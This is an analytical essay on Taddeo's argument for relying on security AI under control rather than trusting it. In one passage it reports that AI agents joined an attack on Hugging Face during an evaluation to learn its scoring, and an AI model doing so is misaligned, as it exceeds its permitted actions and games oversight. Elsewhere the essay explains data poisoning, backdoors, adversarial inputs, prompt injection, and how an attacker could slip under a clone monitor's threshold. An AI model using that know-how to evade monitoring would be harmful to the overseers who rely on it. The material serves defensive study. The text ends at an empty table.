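# Mariarosaria Taddeo on trust, reliance and control of AI in cybersecurity

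## The 2019 paper and its concept of trust

Mariarosaria Taddeo is an Italian philosopher who studies the ethics of digital technology, especially in defence and cybersecurity. She wrote her doctorate on trust in distributed artificial systems and is now Professor of Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies at Oxford, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo*. Since 2019 she has argued that organisations using artificial intelligence (AI) to protect computer systems should rely on it under continuous control rather than trust it. "Trust" and "rely on" are near synonyms in everyday English, but Taddeo gives them separate and rather technical meanings, which readers need to know to judge her argument.

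The view comes from *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (2019), a four-page Perspective, or opinion piece, by Taddeo, Tom McCutcheon and Luciano Floridi in Nature Machine Intelligence. Floridi is a philosopher of information, then at Oxford with Taddeo. McCutcheon worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the UK Ministry of Defence. The paper grew out of a workshop on the ethics of AI in cybersecurity that Dstl and Oxford's Digital Ethics Lab hosted in March 2019, with funding from Dstl and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Taddeo and Floridi received support for their own work through PETRAS, a research hub on the internet of things. The acknowledgements also list the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, Google UK and Facebook.

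Taddeo and her co-authors consider three security tasks, which they call the 3R. Robustness is a system's capacity to keep behaving as expected even when it receives faulty inputs. Their example is software that tests and repairs itself. Response means defeating an attack autonomously and learning from the success. Products already on sale in 2019 did part of this by generating decoys and "honeypots", fake targets that lure intruders. Resilience is the ability to withstand an attack, which AI supports by spotting threats and anomalies in a network.

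They argue that trust in AI for these tasks is unwarranted because attackers can corrupt the AI in ways that are hard to detect. Organisations may still delegate the tasks to AI, but only if they keep control over how it carries them out.

### Trustworthiness as a track record

The concept of trust in that thesis comes from Taddeo's *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010), which sets out to explain "e-trust", meaning trust in digital settings. Taddeo begins with the simplest case, software agents that deal only with one another. These agents have no feelings or mental states, and Taddeo stipulates that they always choose the option that best serves their goals. This removes psychology from the problem, leaving the decision to hand a task to another agent and the question of when that decision is rational.

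Before delegating a task, an agent in this model calculates how trustworthy the candidate (the "trustee") is. It divides the number of the candidate's successful actions by the total number of actions the candidate has performed towards a similar goal, then compares the result with a threshold. For example, a seller who has completed 95 of 100 sales properly passes a threshold of 0.9. Either the designer sets the threshold or the agents derive it from the average performance in the system. Taddeo places the threshold above that average. It also has a minimum, because a rational agent gains nothing from a partner who brings more risk than the agent would run by doing the job alone for the same benefit.

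The score applies to only one kind of goal. An agent with an excellent record of collecting data on a user's purchases may be bad at protecting that user's privacy. Without a record there can be no trust, even if things turn out well. Taddeo compares two new agents to Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who at first deal with each other without trust. The record can come from dealings with other partners. A buyer can consult other buyers' reports, such as online ratings, so even a single transaction between strangers can involve trust.

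Trustworthiness therefore depends on the expectation that past performance will continue. Taddeo likens it to the founding date beneath a firm's name, which the firm offers as a guarantee that its long run of good work will go on. The comparison is apt, but it also shows a weakness in the account, because a past record supports a forecast only if the thing with the record stays the same and meets similar conditions.

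### Trust as a property of a relation

Most writers had treated trust as a relation between two parties: A trusts B. Taddeo thinks this gets the structure wrong. On her account there is first some ordinary relation between the parties, such as buying, and trust is a property of that relation, a way in which the buying happens. She writes it as

T(P(A, B, g)).

Here A is the buyer, B the seller and g the good sold. P is the purchasing relation that connects them, and T is trust, which applies to the whole purchase. Taddeo classes trust as a "second-order" property because it describes a relation and not the agents themselves.

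Taddeo adds the extra layer because she thinks the simpler formula, T(A, B), implies too much. If A trusts B with no task specified, then A trusts B to do anything, including selling honestly, keeping the system secure and managing its flow of information. But trusting a seller on eBay doesn't mean trusting that seller to be a good lawyer. Even if A trusts B to be honest in general, Taddeo argues, this only means that trust applies to every sale in which B is supposed to act honestly, so there is still an underlying relation.

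Trust lowers the effort A must put into reaching the goal, because B performs the task and A no longer watches B do it. A buyer without trust would have to spend time investigating the seller before every purchase. Delegation without supervision is therefore the observable sign of trust in Taddeo's sense, and the trustee's good record justifies the lack of supervision.

### Measuring trust by what supervision costs

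If trust saves effort, then the effort an agent still spends should reveal how much it trusts. Taddeo turns this into a formula,

y = (1 − 2x)³,

where x is the share of its resources (time and energy) that the trustor spends on doing or supervising the task, from 0 to 1, and y is the level of trust, from 1 down to −1. An agent that spends a tenth of its resources has a trust level of 0.8³, or 0.512. At one half the level is zero, which Taddeo describes as neutral. At 0.8 it is (−0.6)³, or −0.216, and any negative value counts as distrust: the agent considers its partner untrustworthy and spends heavily on watching or replacing it.

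Taddeo allows odd powers other than three, with a higher power for a friendlier context. The table shows results for both the cube and the fifth power.

| Resources spent (x) | Trust with power 3 | Trust with power 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.328 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.216 | −0.078 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |

Taddeo takes the same effort to mean less trust in a friendly context. This is reasonable, since checking up on a partner when there is little to fear suggests real doubt. But the formula gives this result only in the upper half of the table. Past x = 0.5, the higher power brings the value closer to zero, so heavy supervision in a safe context counts as milder distrust than the same supervision in a dangerous one, which is the opposite of Taddeo's interpretation. Taddeo does not derive the curve or fit it to data. It is probably best read as an illustration of the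 inverse relation between trust and effort, with little weight on the particular numbers.

Even so, the scale can be applied to the 2019 paper, in which Taddeo and her co-authors would require continuous monitoring of security AI. If that monitoring used more than half of the resources available for the task, the arrangement would count as distrust under the 2010 formula. Taddeo does not draw this inference from the model, but it fits the spirit of the 2019 thesis quite well. The fit is worse when monitoring uses few resources. An automatic check that used a tenth of the resources and caught every fault would score 0.512, well into positive trust, although the trustor had given up no control. The formula measures the resources used for supervision, while the 2019 definitions depend on whether the trustor has control, so they can classify the same arrangement differently.

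People do not calculate like the agents in the model, so Taddeo loosens the definition to include them. She imagines two bank customers. One has read reviews, met an employee and seen her bills paid on time. The other picked a bank at random because he would rather not think about bills. Both trust their banks, because they delegate the task without supervising it. The general definition requires only that the trustor *considers* the trustee trustworthy and that the relation is advantageous to the trustor as a result. Perfectly rational agents never trust without good grounds, so a warning against unwarranted trust makes sense only for trustors like the second customer. By 2019 Taddeo counted many governments and firms among them.

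### "Trust and forget"

In between, Taddeo wrote *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly* (2017), a short solo piece with a similar title but a different message. It appeared in Minds and Machines, the journal she has edited since 2016, and discusses societies whose members take digital technology for granted. She repeats the 2010 account with a more everyday example: Alice tells Bob that the grocery store is shut, and Bob, who trusts her, doesn't go to check or ask how she knows. She then applies the account to software that helps to choose job candidates, diagnose disease or decide on parole.

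Here Taddeo treats trust as indispensable. Supervising each run of a machine-learning algorithm would take so much time and money that using it would no longer be feasible. Similarly, in a society that trusted no doctors, teachers or drivers, everyone would neglect their own work to check on everyone else's. But too much trust is also dangerous, because it can leave a system with no control or coordination. She is most concerned about a habit she calls "trust and forget", in which people hand a task to a technology and stop noticing that it is there. Human control wears away, and people remember the technology only when something goes badly wrong.

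Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Taddeo takes her figures from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), an investigation of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. She concludes that COMPAS is implicitly biased and that its use breaches the human right to a fair trial.

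Both conclusions need qualifying. ProPublica also found that the scores were about equally accurate for the two groups, as 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants with higher scores went on to reoffend. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) disputes ProPublica's statistics, arguing that the journalists wrongly assumed a linear link between age and score, and finds it unlikely that COMPAS depends heavily on proxies for race. But it also finds COMPAS no better than simple models that anyone can inspect. As for the fair trial, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a year before Taddeo's piece, that a judge may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing without violating due process, so long as the score does not determine the outcome and the judge receives written warnings about its limits. This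 ruling under American law does not settle a claim about human rights, but it shows that the breach was far from obvious.

COMPAS may also be a poor example of "trust and forget", because judges who often overrule a program have not forgotten it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk scores in criminal courts and found that judges often override them, and that the scores have had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They add that COMPAS seems closer to a simple linear regression than to the machine learning Taddeo takes it for.

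Taddeo's notation helps here because using it requires naming the task. Judges have delegated the scoring, not the sentencing. They have very little control over the scoring because the vendor has kept secret how the program weighs its factors, which is one of the warnings the Wisconsin court prescribed. So COMPAS is a fair example of trust in the calculation of a risk score, but a poor one of trust in the decision about a person's liberty.

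Better design helps somewhat with "trust and forget", and Taddeo suggests pop-up messages reminding users that an algorithm picked their search results to suit their profile. But she regards such fixes as ad hoc, each tied to one product in one setting. She also argues that the right level of trust depends on what sort of society people want, which engineers cannot settle through design. She asks instead for norms that enforce transparency about how organisations deploy the technology and prescribe meaningful human oversight, for example in security and defence, and for policies that assign liability among designers, providers and users.

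### From trusting correctly to relying with control

The 2017 remedy already included oversight, but its purpose was to make trust responsible, and trust remained the goal. Two years later, Taddeo and colleagues argued that it is a mistake to make trust the goal of standards for security AI.

They define trust as delegating a task "with no (or a very minimal level of) control" over how the trustee performs it. Reliance, by contrast, "envisages some form of control over the execution of a given task", most importantly the power to terminate it. Trustworthiness, as in 2010, is both a prediction, based on past behaviour, of how likely the trustee is to act as expected and a measure of the risk to the trustor if the trustee does not. When that likelihood is too low, or nobody can assess it, trust is unjustified.

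The paper does not draw a sharp line between trust and reliance. Its first definition of trust allows "very minimal" control, but the authors never indicate how much that is, and they later describe trust as delegation without *any* form of control or supervision. A firm that glances at its intrusion detector once a month trusts it on the first definition and perhaps not on the second. The authors cite the 2010 model for trust and *Trust in Technology* (2010), also by Taddeo, for reliance. *Trust in Technology* is an editorial introduction to a journal's special issue. It surveys the contributors' articles and does not define reliance as delegation with control, so that definition appears to have been new in 2019.

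Taddeo and colleagues use "reliable AI" to mean AI that is technically able to do the job but carries too high a risk of unexpected behaviour to be left unmonitored. This phrase can also mislead, because most people would take a reliable machine to be one that needs no watching.

A passing remark in *Modelling trust in artificial agents* shows most clearly how far Taddeo's view later changed. She hoped that people would soon trust armed patrol robots to tell enemy soldiers from civilians, which by her own definition of trust meant letting the robots do so without supervision. By 2019 she would not extend the same trust to a program that scans a network for intruders.

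However, Taddeo had not answered her own earlier point that supervising every run is unfeasible. The 2019 paper mostly avoids this problem by limiting where it requires full control. Taddeo and her co-authors insist on it only for national security and defence, where they think the stakes justify the expense, and they accept that smaller companies may adopt their requirements only in part.

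## Why the paper finds trust in AI unwarranted

Taddeo and colleagues make their case against trust in running prose. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. An organisation should trust an AI system with a security task only if it can assess the system's trustworthiness and finds it high enough for the risk.
2. Nobody can test how the system would respond to every input an attacker might use.
3. A good record does not predict how the system will behave under a new attack. Nor does it show that the system is free of an earlier attack that is lying dormant.
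4. So nobody can assess the system's trustworthiness.
5. So trust in the system is unwarranted.

The fourth step needs more support than it has in the list. Incomplete tests and an unhelpful record would rule out assessment only if there were no other way to assess a system. Taddeo and colleagues do reject one alternative, inspecting the system's internal workings. They argue that AI is too opaque for anyone to reconstruct why it produced a given result, or whether an attack was the cause. But they don't discuss mathematical proof, and much of the trouble with the argument comes from that omission.

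They also treat a risk that nobody can assess as too high. That rule is sensible for a power grid but rather strict for a small firm's spam filter, where even the worst outcome may do little harm.

The reasoning soon reached policymakers. A task force of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, repeated it in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2021), by Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues. Taddeo sat on the advisory board and drafted part of the text, so the report is not independent support for the reasoning.

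### The experiments behind the argument

Taddeo and colleagues cite a handful of laboratory studies to show that attackers can change what an AI system does. In one, *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues studied data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a system learns from. They trained models on a public dataset to predict patients' doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. When poisoned entries made up 8 per cent of the training data, the predicted dose changed by 75.06 per cent for half of the patients.

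The 2019 paper describes these as patients "relying on the system for their treatment", but the experiment used only records, and nobody took the altered doses. The models were linear regressions, which are much simpler than the opaque, self-learning systems that worry Taddeo. The attack was also crude. It aimed to make predictions worse overall, so a hospital with some clean records for testing would probably have noticed. The study is good evidence that a little bad data can do great harm, but it gives weaker support to the claim that such harm is hard to detect.

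Jagielski and colleagues also offered a defence, TRIM, which the 2019 paper leaves out. TRIM fits the model repeatedly while discarding the entries that fit worst, and in most of their experiments it kept the error within 1 per cent of an unpoisoned model's. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger tried a different defence on 26 datasets and concluded that it worked against the attacks they considered.

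Another example is a 3D-printed turtle that a neural network classified as a rifle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) made the turtle for *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They used their access to the inner workings of a standard image classifier to compute a surface pattern that would mislead it from many angles. The classifier labelled 82 of 100 photographs of the turtle as a rifle and 2 as a turtle, although it consistently recognised a printed turtle without the pattern. Taddeo and colleagues present this as a case of manipulating the network's "categorization models", but the attack changed only the input to the network, a technique specialists call evasion.

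The 2019 paper's description of a stop-sign attack fits a different study from the one it cites. In its account, researchers added pictures of stop signs with a special sticker to a network's training data and labelled them as speed limits, so that the network later misread any stop sign with that sticker. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) did this in *BadNets*, creating a backdoor, which is a hidden association that changes a model's behaviour only when a trigger appears. Their networks read more than 90 per cent of stickered stop signs as speed limits. One network made the same mistake with a real stop sign near their office after they stuck a yellow Post-it note on it.

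The study that Taddeo and colleagues cite is *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). For this, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign, without touching the classifier or its training data. The classifier misread the sign in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. (The 2019 paper does cite *BadNets*, but for a point about commercial development services.)

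The slip matters because the two attacks call for different precautions. Screening the training data might catch the mislabelled pictures in *BadNets*, but it would not help against graffiti on a sign. Only the backdoor supports the claim about dormant attacks, and it does so quite well, since the backdoored networks averaged 87 to 90 per cent accuracy on signs without stickers, against 90 per cent for a clean network. With one of the three triggers, however, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent, a drop that a careful buyer might have spotted by comparing the network with a clean one.

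None of these systems protected a computer network, and results from images do not automatically apply to security tools. Someone who alters a malicious program to evade a detector has to keep the program working, whereas changing a few pixels leaves an image usable. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes this difficulty in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but also lists successful attacks on security tools, in which researchers evaded a commercial malware detector and an email protection system. Real attackers tend to use simpler methods. Among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, one team found 100 that attackers had disguised with tricks such as cropping or blurring images.

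### Why tests and track records fall short

Taddeo and colleagues write that the number of ways to disturb an input is "often exorbitantly large". A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, three for each pixel. Suppose an attacker can raise each value by 1, lower it by 1 or leave it alone, changes too slight for people to see. The image then has 3^150,528 variants, or about 10^71,820, and no tester could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

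Testers normally deal with large numbers of inputs by sampling. If a system handles 10,000 randomly chosen inputs without failing, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent. A system with failure rate p would have a (1 − p)^10,000 chance of such a run, which is below 5 per cent when p exceeds about 0.0003.

But this bound holds only for inputs that resemble the sample. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately and may search for those on which the system fails. The bound doesn't rule out a backdoor either, because a trigger that never appears in the sample causes no failures there. A clean system and a backdoored one could both score a perfect 1 on the success ratio from Taddeo's 2010 model. This is the most convincing part of the argument, and it counts as much against that measure as against trust in AI.

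Later work suggests that planting a backdoor may also take very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

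A hundred poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular uses. This backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

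It is less clear whether such backdoors would last. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the initial training would survive the safety training that developers normally add afterwards. In another experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that larger models and more harmful behaviours may not follow the same pattern. The company also thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. Defenders benefit from this only if they carry out those inspections, so the finding gives little support for trusting a model instead of checking it.

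### Proof instead of exhaustive testing

Taddeo and colleagues conclude from the huge number of possible inputs that assessing robustness is "often a computationally intractable problem". This does not follow, because the huge number means only that the inputs can't all be checked one at a time.

A very simple classifier might multiply each of the 150,528 values by a weight, add up the results and choose a label according to whether the total is above or below zero. If an attacker can change each value by at most 1, the total can change by at most the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. If the original total is further from zero than that, all 10^71,820 variants receive the same label. The tester can prove this with one long addition, without trying any of the variants.

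Neural networks are far more complicated, but researchers can give some of them guarantees of this sort, called certified robustness. NIST describes two main approaches. Formal verification analyses the network mathematically, but it takes a lot of computation and scales poorly to large models. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the network's most common answer, so researchers can prove that no change to the input below a certain size would alter that answer. It works even for classifiers trained on very large image collections, though it usually certifies only some inputs and tends to reduce accuracy.

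Jagielski and colleagues also proved a guarantee for TRIM, a defence against poisoning. For plain linear regression, it keeps the error to about 1.25 times that of a clean model if there are at most a fifth as many poisoned entries as clean ones. The proof assumes that TRIM finds the best possible fit, which it may not always do.

Taddeo and colleagues could fairly reply that such guarantees are too narrow to justify trust. A certificate covers only changes of a stated kind and size, and attackers can try something else, such as adding a Post-it note. It also guarantees only that an answer is stable, not that it is right. A backdoored network could give the same wrong answer to a stop sign with a sticker on it and to every slight variation on that sign. NIST likewise finds that widely used machine-learning methods have no security proofs comparable to those in cryptography, and it reports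 that one team of researchers got around 13 published defences.

This reply preserves most of the argument but narrows its conclusion. Trust is unwarranted wherever an attacker can use an attack the guarantee doesn't cover, which probably includes most security work today. It might still be warranted for a small component whose possible inputs are strictly limited.

Taddeo's definition treats trustworthiness as a prediction from past behaviour, which makes it hard to see that a proof can also justify trust. An engineer who has proved that a component cannot fail in a certain way has better grounds for not monitoring it for that failure than any run of successes could provide.

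### Ordinary software and human staff

The argument may also prove too much. Conventional programs accept more inputs than anyone can test, and years of good service do not rule out a hidden flaw or a backdoor. An employee with a spotless record may have taken a bribe last week. If these facts make trust unwarranted, trust in conventional programs and employees is as unwarranted as trust in AI.

For software, the best reply is that AI differs from it only in degree, but by a large degree. Organisations can often audit open-source code for weaknesses, but NIST warns that they may not be able to audit a model's weights, the numbers set during training. NIST also points to theoretical work on hidden malicious functions that no inspection could detect, although nobody has yet shown that these are practical.

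David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts two kinds of attack in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with queries that keep commands and data apart. In prompt injection, a language model follows instructions hidden in material it was only meant to process, such as a command in a CV to approve the candidate. Language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, since they only predict the next piece of text. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully fix the problem.

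This directly affects security tasks, because a model that screens suspicious emails constantly reads text written by attackers. David C advises developers to limit what the system can do, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is intolerable. This advice is stricter than the 2019 paper, which allows delegation under control even for critical infrastructure.

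The comparison with staff is harder to answer. Employees can lose their jobs or go to prison, which gives an employer some reason beyond their record to expect good behaviour. The scale of the risk also differs, because a flaw in a widely used model is present in every copy, whereas one bribed employee does not corrupt every colleague. In *The Cybersecurity Crisis of Artificial Intelligence*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo argue that putting language models into established applications such as search engines has created critical vulnerabilities with "uniquely scalable characteristics".

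Taddeo could also accept that her argument applies to human staff. Organisations with serious enemies generally do not trust their staff in her sense, since they log access to sensitive systems and require a second person to approve large payments. But the argument would then be mainly about having enemies, with AI as one case among many. If taken too far, it would also conflict with her 2017 view that a society could not function if everyone supervised everyone else.

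### Misbehaviour without an attacker

In all the paper's examples, the danger comes from an outside attacker who poisons data, disguises an input or plants a trigger. But the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI's own agents joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

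A case like this supports the paper's conclusion but not its premises. Trustworthiness in Taddeo's sense depends on whether the trustee will behave as expected, so a failure counts against it whatever the cause. But clean training data and resistance to hostile inputs would not stop agents from taking a harmful route to a goal on their own.

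## Reliance with control: the three requirements

Taddeo and colleagues want standards and certification bodies to require three forms of control over security AI. Suppliers would have to develop their models in house, train them against hostile inputs and, after deployment, constantly compare them with a second copy.

The paper calls for full compliance in critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and water supply, and in national security and defence. Smaller firms may choose among the measures according to their business and the system they need to protect. But the paper doesn't say which requirements to prioritise, which is a serious omission because they depend on one another.

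### In-house development

"In house" here means on the supplier's premises, not the customer's. An electricity company may still buy its security AI, but the supplier should build the model itself, collect and check the training and test data directly, and store everything securely. Many developers instead rent computing power or ready-made AI tools from cloud services, and an intruder who breaches the service may reach both the model and its training data. Taddeo and colleagues expect in-house development to rule out many attacks that depend on internet connections, though not all attacks.

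It does not stop a dishonest employee of the supplier, or attackers who only need to show the finished system a misleading input, such as a stop sign with stickers on it. Checking the data also works only if the supplier can inspect what it collects, which is feasible for a company's own network records but much less feasible for billions of pages of public text.

This last limit matters more now than in 2019. The strongest models of 2026 come from a few companies, and most customers use them as online services. Some of these companies, including OpenAI and Google, have become defence contractors, as Taddeo and Sutcliffe (2025) note in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, an interview about Taddeo's book of the same name. The companies behind the strongest models build them in house but train them largely on public text, and the experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that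 very few poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor. A leading model may therefore meet the requirement for in-house development but fail the one about data.

An organisation that wants more control can run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained weights, on its own computers. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Giving up the leading services may therefore leave the organisation about half a year behind, which seems acceptable if it prevents attacks through a breached cloud service. But the organisation still cannot check what the training data contained. Both models also come from Chinese companies, which a Western defence ministry would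 be unlikely to consider reliable suppliers.

The alternative is a small model that a supplier trains for one task on data it has collected itself. Taddeo and colleagues seem to have this in mind, since they want models developed specifically for the task. Such a model may be only slightly less capable at sorting network traffic when the customer has years of records. It would probably be much less capable at work that needs broad ability, such as finding flaws in unfamiliar code, and attackers can still use stronger models. In-house development therefore looks sensible for narrow detection tasks but risky as a general rule.

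The UK Ministry of Defence allows outside suppliers, but its 2024 directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936) requires evidence that their AI merits the same confidence as AI developed within the Ministry. The Ministry acknowledges that most developers use commercial or open-source tools, libraries and data. Suppliers who do so must give compelling reasons why these components do not undermine confidence in the product. The Ministry also requires suppliers to document the origin of all training and test data, partly to exclude vulnerabilities planted by an adversary. Documenting the data behind a model trained on much of the public web may be almost as hard as developing a model in-house.

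### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers expose a system to deliberately hostile inputs so that it learns to withstand them. Taddeo and colleagues envisage one AI system attacking another, which adjusts itself after each failure. Ordinary training looks for the settings that make a model's average error small. Adversarial training looks for those that keep the error small even when an attacker has disturbed each input in the most damaging way available:

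min over θ of E[ max over d in D of L(θ, x + d, y) ].

Here θ is the model's settings, x is an input, y is the correct answer, L is the error, and E is the average over the training data. The attacker picks a disturbance d from a permitted set D to maximize the error, and the developer then picks θ to minimize the average error that results.

Taddeo and colleagues note that the method works only as well as the "refinement" of the attacking model, and they want standards to set an appropriate level, although they do not propose one. In the formula, the attacker can be too weak because it searches D badly, so the system learns to resist only mediocre attacks, or because D itself is too narrow. If D contains only tiny changes to each pixel, the training gives no reason to expect the system to resist a sticker, which changes a few pixels a great deal. A standard could list the attacks that developers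 must include and how much computing they must use on each, but it would leave out attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

How well the training carries over to new attacks is therefore crucial. Researchers have got around so many published defences that a supplier's success against its own simulated attacks is weak evidence that its defence will hold against an opponent who has studied it.

Backdoors are even harder to find through adversarial training, because the simulated attacker has to discover the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a string of ten lower-case letters. There are 26^10 possible strings (about 1.4 × 10^14), so an attacker testing a million per second would need up to four and a half years to try them all. Searches that exploit the model's internal workings may be faster, but a system can pass demanding adversarial training and still contain a backdoor.

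### How the clone works

The monitoring requirement is the most original part of the paper. The provider keeps a clone, which is a second copy of the deployed system in controlled conditions. Taddeo and colleagues distinguish it from a "digital twin", meaning a simulation, because the clone is the same system running elsewhere. The procedure has five steps:

1. The provider copies the system and isolates the copy.
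2. Staff regularly attack the clone in exercises modelled on real attacks and record its behaviour as a baseline.
3. The provider compares the deployed system with this baseline around the clock.
4. A difference above a set level, the divergence threshold, raises an alert, and the degree of alert depends on the divergence.
5. Staff investigate and, if necessary, shut the system down.

The provider sets the threshold case by case, according to the risk. A threshold that is too low causes false alarms that make monitoring impractical, and one that is too high lets real attacks pass unnoticed.

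The paper leaves unclear which inputs the clone receives. The provider might send it a copy of every live input and compare the two outputs one by one. Differences would then be easy to interpret, because identical systems would be handling identical inputs. But if the deployed system misclassified a disguised file, the clone would too, so the comparison would miss it. If the clone instead received only the exercise inputs, the provider would look for broader patterns, such as the deployed system starting to behave as the clone did under attack. This could reveal disguised inputs, but ordinary changes in traffic would also produce so many differences that a threshold of zero would be unworkable. The cases below therefore assume identical inputs.

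The clone is most useful when an intruder tampers with the deployed system after the provider has made the copy. Even if the intruder plants a backdoor and doesn't use it for a year, its first use makes the two systems' outputs differ, because the clone still gives the normal answer to the same input. By then one bad decision may have taken effect, unless the system waits for the comparison before acting. The provider could often catch the intrusion sooner with a simpler check, by computing a cryptographic hash of the model's file. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, but the clone can also reveal tampering with the software around the model.

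If an attacker poisoned the training data, however, both copies contain the backdoor. When the trigger appears, both give the same wrong answer, so there is no divergence and no alert. Taddeo and colleagues defend their requirements with the example of a threat detector whose backdoor lets a chosen attack go undetected, but comparison with a clone would miss that backdoor if it was there before the copying. The provider could instead use a separately built system, trained by other people on other data, for comparison. That system would be less likely to share the backdoor, but it would also give different answers from the deployed one for many harmless inputs.

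The same difficulty arises when AI agents pursue a goal in a harmful way without having been tampered with, because their clones would probably do the same. Providers then need to judge the behaviour itself. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such judgements possible are weakening in frontier models.

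If a system keeps learning after deployment, it will diverge from an unchanged clone for legitimate reasons, so false alarms multiply. If the provider trains the clone on the same live data, any poison in the data enters both copies. If the provider instead replaces the clone with a fresh copy every week, an attacker can avoid detection by making small changes. For example, if the threshold is 1 per cent and the attacker changes 0.5 per cent of the system's decisions each week, no comparison raises an alert, but after a year the attacker may have changed up to 26 per cent of the decisions.

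A better solution is to stop the system learning continuously. The provider can collect new data, retrain the model offline, test it and then install the new version in both places. This is awkward for the paper, because Taddeo and colleagues justify constant monitoring partly by pointing out that AI systems learn and change, but the clone works best with a system that stays fixed between updates.

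These cases also show why partial adoption is risky for smaller firms. A firm that paid only for a clone would have no protection against a backdoor introduced during the original training, and a long run without alerts might give it false confidence. Many such firms would probably make better use of a small budget by choosing a supplier carefully and checking the model's fingerprint regularly.

### Can the threshold be zero?

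With a threshold of 0 per cent, every difference between a system and its clone raises an alert. Taddeo and colleagues warn that this could make monitoring unfeasible in general, but they think it may be workable for systems that meet the other two requirements. They argue that such systems should seldom diverge from their clones and that a divergence is less likely to be a false alarm.

Comparing a system with its clone could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the system makes 10 million decisions a day, of which 0.01 per cent differ from the clone's for harmless reasons and 5 differ because of an attack. Staff would receive 1,005 alerts a day, only 0.5 per cent of them real. If each alert took ten minutes to investigate, the work would fill about 21 eight-hour shifts every day. For half the alerts to be real, the rate of harmless differences would have to fall by a factor of 200, to one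 decision in 2 million.

In-house development and adversarial training would not obviously bring that about. They are mainly meant to prevent successful attacks, and with fewer successful attacks, a smaller share of alerts would be real. If they cut the attack-caused differences from 5 to 1, only about 0.1 per cent of alerts would be real. Adversarial training might help somewhat if the two copies received slightly different inputs, since it makes a system less sensitive to small disturbances. But harmless differences between identical systems with identical inputs mostly have other causes. Many language models generate words partly at random, and chips can round numbers differently when they do the same sums in a different order.

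Engineers can remove much of this variation by fixing the random choices and using identical hardware and software. They can also rerun both systems whenever the outputs differ. If the harmless differences are random and independent, only 0.01 per cent of the 1,000 would recur, or one every ten days, while differences due to tampering would normally persist. Nearly all remaining alerts would be real. But harmless differences probably cluster around borderline inputs, so many would recur. If half did, staff would still face 505 alerts a day, about 1 per cent of them real.

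A zero threshold is therefore plausible for a fixed classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, but much less plausible for an AI agent that responds to attacks over many steps. Once the deployed system and its clone choose different actions, the attacker's next move depends on what the deployed system did, so the clone's later decisions are no longer a fair comparison.

### How later documents changed the requirements

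The three requirements reappeared in 2021 in two documents that Taddeo helped to write. These were the Brussels task force's report (Pupillo and colleagues) and *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* (Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues), published in *Philosophy & Technology*. The table compares both documents with the original paper and JSP 936.

| Document | In-house development | Adversarial training | Monitoring after deployment |
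|---|---|---|---|
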